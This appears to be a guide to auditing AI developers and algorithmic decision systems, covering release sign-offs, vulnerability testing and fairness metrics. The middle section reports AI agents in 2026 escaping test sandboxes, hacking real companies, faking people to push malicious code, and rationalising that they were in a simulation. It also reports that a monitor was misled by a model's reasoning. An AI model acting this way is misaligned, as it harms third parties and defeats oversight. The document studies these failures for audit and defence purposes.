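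Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. There was other evidence for this. Mowshowitz points out that a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Three of those cases involved hacking real websites. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a control it is now building to prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. An auditor would want to test this control by trying to run such an agent.

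### Rules with something missing

Staff can follow every written procedure and still leave out something essential if the procedures omit it. In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan that it had inspected for three days the previous October. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, an article on a site about drug-manufacturing rules, describes it as the first FDA warning letter relating to AI. The company told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA found that nobody had properly reviewed these documents, which was itself a violation.

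The company had also sold its drugs without process validation, meaning it had not gathered evidence that its manufacturing process reliably produced drugs of the required quality. When the inspectors raised this, the company said it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

The inspectors found the omission because they could compare the work with federal regulations. If they had only compared it with the company's own procedures, they might not have noticed. A reviewer of an AI developer often has no equivalent regulations to use, because the developer wrote many of the safety rules itself. The reviewer then has to work out what a competent set of rules would contain before checking whether anyone follows them.

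The AI agent does not explain all of Purolea's problems. The inspectors also saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed each batch's production records before release, a lapse similar to the missing sign-off. It had also accepted its suppliers' certificates without establishing that their tests were reliable, much as Anthropic left the vetting of contractors to its vendors. The FDA rejected the company's reply to the inspectors' findings because it included no documents showing that anything had changed.

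Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear whatever the AI produces. A later inspector would also have to check that these reviews are really done, since someone who approves forty pages in two minutes can't have read them properly.

### Pressure, silence and informal decisions

A release can pass every test described so far and still be the result of a bad decision. Suppose the chief executive announces on Monday that a model will come out on Wednesday, and the head of safety gets the safety results on Tuesday evening. The head of safety signs the form on time, but might have asked for another week if the date had not already been announced. An engineer who saw an odd result may have decided not to bring it up so close to the release. If the executives had already agreed on the release by phone,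 the minutes of the official meeting will show a short discussion and no objections.

Auditors can learn some of what happens in practice from informal records. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August risk report misrepresented or left out what the company knew. According to The Next Web, Claude wrote that the decision to raise the rating for misalignment risk "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also criticised one section as too reassuring, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them. Claude took 24 minutes, far less than a person would need to read so much. But it was reviewing its own developer's assessment of Claude models, a conflict of interest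 it acknowledged, and it had no access to unrecorded conversations.

An outside reviewer can compare a company's internal review with the final report to see which objections the company answered and which it dropped. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had both Anthropic's risk report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it.

The auditor also has to talk to people in confidence. Kim and colleagues learned through interviews about the pressure to use AI that led to the document-tagging tool. The auditor, rather than management, should choose whom to interview, and should include junior staff and people who have left. Specific questions work better than general ones. People tend to answer "Do you feel able to raise concerns?" with a polite yes, but "When did someone last delay a release, and what happened to them?" prompts an account that the auditor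 can check against other people's accounts and the records. Confidentiality is limited in a small team. If only three people ran a test, their manager can probably guess who talked about it, so the auditor may have to use the interview as a lead and find a document that supports the finding without exposing anyone.

A whistleblower channel lets staff or contractors report a problem at any time, not only when an auditor interviews them, and the problem can be one that no auditor would have thought to ask about. Reports should go to someone outside the person's chain of command, such as the chief audit executive or a board member, because the manager may be the problem. An auditor can test the channel like any other control, by sending a test report and timing the response. The auditor can also trace earlier reports to find out whether anyone acted on them and whether the people who made them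 still work there. If the channel has received no reports, there may be nothing to report, or nobody may trust it. An anonymous survey asking whether staff know about the channel and would use it can help the auditor judge which is more likely.

Some employees eventually make their concerns public. Associated Press (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had announced his resignation, warning that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His statement is evidence of serious disagreement, but it does not identify a rule that anyone broke. An auditor interviewing him in confidence beforehand could have asked which decisions he thought the company had rushed, and then looked up the sign-offs for those decisions.

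## How are serious vulnerabilities found before and after release?

A company can follow all its release rules and still ship a product with a weakness that nobody thought to test for. In an AI product, the weakness may be in the model, the filters around it, or ordinary software such as the login system and the tools an agent can use. Usually an attacker has to find and exploit it, but in several tests during 2026, AI models found openings on their own and broke into real companies' systems.

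Reviewers often find more weaknesses than a developer can fix at once, so they have to decide which are serious. They can ask how easy a weakness is to exploit, how much harm it allows, how many people or systems it reaches, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Suppose a reviewer finds two weaknesses in a bank's chatbot. Anyone can get it to write rude poems about the bank, and a specialist can make it reveal other customers' messages after a week's work. The first is far easier to exploit, but the second is more serious, partly because the bank cannot undo the disclosure. The second may also become easier to exploit, since others can copy the specialist's method in minutes once it is published. The reviewer should therefore also consider how easy a weakness would be to exploit for someone who already has the method.

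Severity also depends on what the product can do. If the bank later lets the chatbot move money, users might be able to coax it into making payments in the same way they coaxed it into writing rude poems.

### Ways of searching

Expert red-teamers are good at finding weaknesses that take several innocent-looking steps to exploit, and they can tell whether an answer would actually help someone cause harm. But a small team can try only a limited number of attacks.

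In an automated search, a program (often another AI model) tries thousands of variations and scores the results. It can find rare failures, and the developer can repeat it on every new version. It misses failures that the scoring doesn't detect and situations its designers didn't set up. People can also wrongly dismiss its results. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer.

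Security testers examine the software around the model, including its accounts, permissions, stored keys and network connections. They can find an open connection regardless of how the model responds in conversation, but they can't tell what the model will do with a tool it is allowed to use. Evaluators need this testing too, because they have access to other companies' models. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

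Users, independent researchers and other companies also report weaknesses. They see the product in real use and don't share the developer's assumptions. However, their reports come after the product is exposed, and only if somebody notices a problem and knows whom to tell.

### What short tests before release can conclude

Government institutes test some models before the public can use them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into.

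These tests mostly measure what a model can do, which helps reviewers rate vulnerabilities. If a model without filters can carry out a network attack, a way around its filters is serious. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* notes that results on AISI's range vary considerably with the tester's budget. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 of the range's 32 steps in the best of ten attempts. An attacker with more money might get further, so a failure on a small budget is weak evidence of safety.

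METR's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models concern a different danger, the automation of AI research, but they show how little a short test can establish. In March 2026, METR had limited time to test an early version of Mythos Preview. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a human expert would need) at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

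In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on seeing the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and on a little more evidence from Anthropic. METR said a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

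For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests over ten business days of access. It could examine much more this way than with 38 tasks, but an error in Anthropic's scores could carry over into METR's conclusion.

Readers can easily mistake such a test for general approval of the model. In its September summary on another model, Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) said that it had not set out to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment. A summary can also be out of date when it is published. METR's (2026) summary on Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November but gave observations from 23 September on an early snapshot, and it referred readers to METR's better-informed October assessment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues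 (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so longer access may not be enough in future.

### When a result lapses

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, tools and safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If an attack fails against Fable, its safeguards may have stopped it, so the same attack could still work on Mythos.

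The same problem arises when a product changes. A new filter may fix an old weakness or create another, and a new tool can make a trivial weakness dangerous, as with the bank's payments. After one such change, Anthropic amended a section of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to say that the concerns described there related to an earlier version of the safeguards.

A developer can keep every attack that has worked and rerun the whole set after each change. This catches old weaknesses that return but not new ones, so some of each retest should be a fresh search by people who haven't seen the old attacks. Retesting on a schedule also makes sense, even if the developer has changed nothing, because attackers get better tools and outside services change.

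### Tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

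The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the company found.

The incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that there was no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also did not limit where the model could look. A fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, involved the same supplier and the same kind of fault.

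| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems with credentials from one of them | Argued that it was still in a simulation |
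| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |

On 23 July, Anthropic started its search and stopped all cyber evaluations. By the next day, it had found the first three incidents. The two victims it initially reached had not noticed the break-ins, so a lack of outside complaints would have been poor evidence that nothing had happened.

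According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used an AI agent in its first search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missed runs included the fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

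Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

### What the searches could miss

The first search covered runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. Choosing runs this way was risky because a mistaken belief about internet access had caused the incidents. As with the release forms, it is safer to start from an independent record of every run and require a reason for each exclusion.

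Before July, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A small sample would probably have missed the three incidents in the first search, which involved only six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of those six (1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.059), and a 95% chance would have required sampling about 39% of the runs. A sample of 59 releases can show that staff often ignore a sign-off rule, but it is nearly useless for finding a disaster that happens less than once in 20,000 runs.

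The wider search is much stronger evidence, though it could find only what its two stages could recognise. Finding the four known incidents again was a sensible check, but a search that misses half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. The model's own reasoning can also mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident to one of its existing monitors, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A careful reviewer would run a large search both with and without the reasoning. METR has also scanned its own evaluations and has no evidence that agents hacked anyone, but it describes the scan as initial.

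Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident while preparing evidence for METR. To hand over "all the relevant transcripts", a team has to decide which transcripts that includes, a question it can leave vague when searching its own files. An outsider can make such discoveries more likely by asking for a count of runs by month, supplier and type of test, and then comparing it with other records. Anthropic's agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasts eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which is useful because the first search had dated the earliest incident to April.

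Anthropic also had to withdraw part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models said they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model had decided to stop. Anthropic then reran the models from various points in the transcripts with the evidence changed. Stronger hints that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped by luck the first time. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, and says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

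Tests before release had not revealed this. When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic described its level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its intended limits. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. Both rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was provoking the models, and models that called the environment fake were correct. Still, the original assessment had missed a large gap between the two models. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited the incidents as a reason for rating alignment risk higher.

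### The separate incident at AISI

AISI also had an incident that month, but with a different cause. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most that a capable attacker could achieve. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

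Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would behave this way. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also set up the task wrongly in some runs, which made it appear to the agent that no permitted solution existed.

AISI's general security monitoring detected the incident on 28 July, when it flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had started on 25 July, and monitoring designed for the test might have stopped it sooner. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

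### Disclosing a fault and checking the fix

Someone who finds a serious vulnerability should first tell whoever can stop the harm, usually the developer or operator of the affected system. Victims need to know quickly so that they can change passwords and look for damage. AISI briefed authorities including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day of the discovery, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Before publishing, it also told GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. Anthropic found its first three incidents on a Friday and notified the victims on the Monday. It had already stopped the tests, but the victims spent the weekend unaware that an outsider had their credentials.

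Choosing when to publish is harder. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it publicly, because the description can help attackers. But other developers may have the same fault. If OpenAI had waited 90 days, Anthropic might not have started looking until October. Whoever finds a fault can often disclose its type early and withhold the details. Anthropic published six days after finding the three incidents and withheld most of the transcripts to protect the victims. It later revised its explanation, so an early report should probably concentrate on what happened and leave the causes for later.

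To verify a fix, a reviewer first reproduces the fault on the old version, since a test that never triggered the fault can't show that it was fixed. The reviewer then repeats the test on the new version, tries variations, and checks that ordinary requests still work. Ideally, the person who found the fault or another outsider does this. Replaying only one incident can mislead. For example, Anthropic tested a filter from its coding product against the first three incidents, though it had not built the filter for this purpose. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

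Anthropic also changed the rules for outside companies that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, they must now run cyber tests without internet access and verify before each evaluation that access is blocked. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, state its limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), and monitor runs live. A reviewer could test the isolation check by leaving a connection open in a harmless dummy environment and seeing whether anyone stops the evaluation from starting.

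## How can a review measure harm to particular groups?

A welfare office might use software to choose which applications its investigators check, and the software might wrongly flag migrants more often than other applicants. To test whether the software is "unfair to migrants", a reviewer has to define unfairness as something that can be counted.

The reviewer first names the decision, here the choice to investigate an application. The people affected are everyone who applied during a given period, including those whom the office never investigated. The harm is an investigation without good cause, which can mean handing over bank records, an unannounced home visit and a late payment. The reviewer then picks a comparison, such as migrants and non-migrants whose applications were in order. Comparing the software with the staff who previously made the choice is also useful, since they may have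 been unfair too. The reviewer needs data on each applicant's group, the software's decision, and whether the application had a serious fault. Data on faults is usually the hardest to get, because the office finds them only in applications it investigates.

### Error rates that conflict

Suppose a system flags people who it predicts will meet some condition, such as having a faulty application. Reviewers can describe its mistakes with these rates:

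- The false positive rate is the share of people who do not meet the condition whom the system flags anyway.
- The true positive rate is the share of people who meet the condition whom the system flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who really meet the condition.

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people meet the condition, and in group B, 200 do. The system has the same precision and true positive rate in both.

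| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the condition | 500 | 200 |
| Do not meet it | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person in group A who has done nothing wrong is four times as likely to get one. The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave an equation that explains why. If *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that meets the condition, then:

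false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true positive rate

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, only the base rate *p* can differ, so unequal base rates always result in unequal false positive rates.

The developer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making another rate unequal. Raising group B's rate to 20% would mean wrongly flagging 160 people and would reduce precision in that group to 50%. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping precision at 80% would mean flagging only 125 people, 100 of them correctly, so the system would miss 400 of the 500 people it should flag.

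This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, answered that high-risk ratings were about equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, because the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, equal precision and equal true positive rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The true positive rate was also higher for black defendants, which accounts for the rest of the gap.

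*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. The result concerns three conditions. A score of 30%, for example, should mean a 30% chance of the outcome in each group. People who have the outcome should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal, and even coming close to all three requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates. The proof covers human decisions as well as software. If a developer reports passing all three tests despite imperfect predictions and clearly different base rates, the reviewer should ask how large a difference between groups the tests allowed.

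The reviewer therefore has to choose a measure and justify it. When a flag leads to a penalty, the false positive rate is a natural choice because it measures the risk to innocent people. When a flag leads to help, the people the system misses are harmed, so the true positive rate matters more. Precision matters to officials who act on the flags, because they have a reason to treat two groups differently if flags are correct more often for one group than for the other. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for jobs and university admissions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. It is best to write down the measure and the reason for it before seeing any results, since a developer with several measures to choose from can often find one that makes the system look fair. In Dataetisk Råd's *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), Johan Busse, the chair of Denmark's Data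 Ethics Council, urged authorities to understand which forms of bias they accept when they adopt an algorithm.

### Health spending and health need

All these rates depend on correct records of who meets the condition. In the COMPAS dispute, the records included only the reoffending that the authorities noticed. If the police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high, and a reviewer who trusts the record will mistake part of the unfairness for a fact about the group.

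The classic case of a faulty record comes from a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with their later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. At the score that qualified a patient automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than White patients, who had 3.8.

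The algorithm did not use race. Its developer trained it to predict each patient's costs, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. An accurate prediction of costs therefore understated Black patients' need, and a reviewer who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs fairly would have approved it.

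Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated a correction, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which an algorithm can only predict. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) therefore overstates what a new prediction target would achieve when it attributes this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms, changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

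Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%. A developer who cites human review as a safeguard against bias should be able to show a comparison like this.

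The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

To find a fault like this, the reviewer identifies exactly what the model predicts, then compares it with a separate measure of what the organisation wants to know. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because the hospital's records contained both costs and health. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue more broadly that auditors may end up approving an unfair policy if they start work only once the organisation has settled on an objective for its system. The reviewer therefore needs permission to question the objective, but a narrow scope can rule that out.

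### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam took far more care than most developers and still found bias in a live trial of Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which began in 2019. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model that let staff see how it reached its results, trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and obtained approval from its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, among others.

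The investigative newsroom behind Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the model's results. For the first version, they were:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
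| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (100% minus precision) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last because flags on their applications were more often wrong. The table also implies different base rates, with about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants having applications worth investigating.

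The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The reason is defensible, but the choice made the problem look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off on that measure but 70% worse off on the false positive rate.

To correct the bias, the city gave less weight in training to past faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more weight to their sound ones. It did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. In tests on earlier applications, this removed most of the nationality gap on the city's chosen measure. But the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. The improvement was enough for the city to try the model on live applications in 2023.

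The biases then reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was not noticeably better at finding faulty applications. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's cut-off was probably too low. That would explain the extra flags but not the reversal, for which Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation.

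In November 2023, the city ended the project after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and caseworkers went back to screening applications by themselves. This did not make the process fair. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The live trial worked because the city had decided in advance to check for bias and acted on the result. The public record is less satisfactory. Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

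### How many cases a comparison needs

Part of the reversal could have been chance. Suppose a system's true error rate is 5% in one group and 7% in another. Reviewers usually want 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200

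With 300 cases per group, the reviewer would miss this difference more than four times in five. A finding of "no significant difference" would then reflect the size of the sample, so the reviewer should publish the range of differences that the data cannot rule out.

For a false positive rate, only people who do not meet the condition count as cases. If 20% of a group meet it, the reviewer needs about 2,750 people from that group to get 2,200 cases. For a true positive rate, where only people who meet the condition count, the reviewer needs 11,000. The data may not include that many people from a small minority. Even with a very large majority group for comparison, the minority would still need more than 1,000 cases.

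Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications in its pilot. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of men, close to the figure for Dutch applicants in the table, a reviewer would need about 2,200 men and 2,200 women to detect a 22% relative difference reliably. The pilot was too small for that, so the 22% difference is weak evidence about what would have happened over several years. Stopping was still reasonable because the city, as its project manager put it, could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

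Splitting the groups further makes the problem worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, warned that a model corrected for nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. Each split leaves fewer cases in each group and adds a comparison. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons in a perfectly fair system has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Reviewers can choose the few most important comparisons in advance and treat the others as leads to check on new data.

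Combining data from several jobs to get a larger sample can hide a difference between groups. Suppose an employer has two jobs, each with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. Its software recommends 200 Black and 300 white applicants for the first job, and 300 of each for the second. American regulators use a rule of thumb that a tool has an "adverse impact" if it recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group (The American Bazaar, 2026). The software fails this test for the first job, where Black applicants are recommended at 67% of the white rate, but passes when the two jobs are combined, because the figure rises to 83%.

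*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million real applications, all screened by one vendor's algorithms, and analysed positions separately rather than pooling them. Of the applications from Black applicants, 25.87% went to positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%. Only about one position in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants, according to eWeek's *Stanford Study*, so those positions must have attracted a large share of Black applicants' applications. Fortune (2026) reported the researchers' concern that official guidance on New York City's hiring-audit law appears to tell auditors to pool data across positions and employers.

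The 80% rule compares recommendation rates without accounting for which applicants could do the job, so a failure is a reason to investigate further. The vendor's software scored applicants on online games. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed that behaviour in the games was a proxy for race, but said the team had no causal evidence.

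### A reoffending score that nobody tested for discrimination

Dutch probation staff use a tool called OxRec to estimate whether a suspect or offender will reoffend within two years, and their advice can reach a judge. For its 2026 public audit, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) read the program code and found that the probation service had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners when it introduced OxRec in 2018. This raised the estimates for non-prisoners and lowered them for prisoners. The software also gave too little weight to drug problems.

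The inspectors simulated the possible combinations of answers with and without these and other faults. About 21% of cases were in the wrong risk category for general reoffending (14.4% too low and 6.7% too high), and about 6% were for violent reoffending. They did not investigate how much the errors had changed the advice or the sentences.

OxRec's developers built it on data about Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and the original formula added risk for a migration background. The probation service did not want to use that variable, so everyone received 30.75% of the added risk, because that share of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. But the formula still included income and a neighbourhood score, either of which could act as a proxy for migration background. The service also treated everyone as having no severe mental illness, which made the estimates too low for people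 who had one.

In 2020, Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch professor, warned that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service judged that there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure it. The inspectors could therefore report that two variables might discriminate, but not how many people they harmed. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that using such variables can be justified under strict conditions, and that the probation service was now looking into possible discrimination. To do that, the service will need to calculate error rates by group after it has repaired the software.

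### People missing from the data

The health algorithm, Smart Check and OxRec all left out race or nationality, or neutralised it. A reviewer still needs that information to check the results, and organisations often don't collect it or cannot legally share it. Obermeyer and colleagues could use the race that patients had reported to the hospital. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual records. The journalists instead wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data, and received only totals. This protects privacy, but the reviewer has to trust the organisation to run the tests honestly. The city also could not reproduce some of its own earlier figures exactly.

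If there are no records of people's groups, a reviewer can ask a sample of people to state their group, or guess it from names or addresses. Guessing tends to hide differences between groups. Suppose two equally large groups have false positive rates of 20% and 5%, and the reviewer puts a random 20% of each into the wrong group. The measured rates become 17% and 8%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 9.

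Smart Check learned from past investigations, so its dataset left out people whom caseworkers had never suspected. If caseworkers had overlooked faulty applications from one group, the model could learn that the group rarely made mistakes. A reviewer can correct for this by having experts examine a random sample of unflagged applications. Preferably, this would have no consequences for the applicants, as when Amsterdam re-examined flagged applications before its pilot.

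People who never apply are harder to find. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to look for residents who were entitled to welfare but had not claimed it. Similarly, everyone in the health study had insurance, so its results cannot show bias against people without it. A reviewer can compare the dataset with a census or survey to see who is missing, but must look outside it for them.

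### What affected people can tell a reviewer

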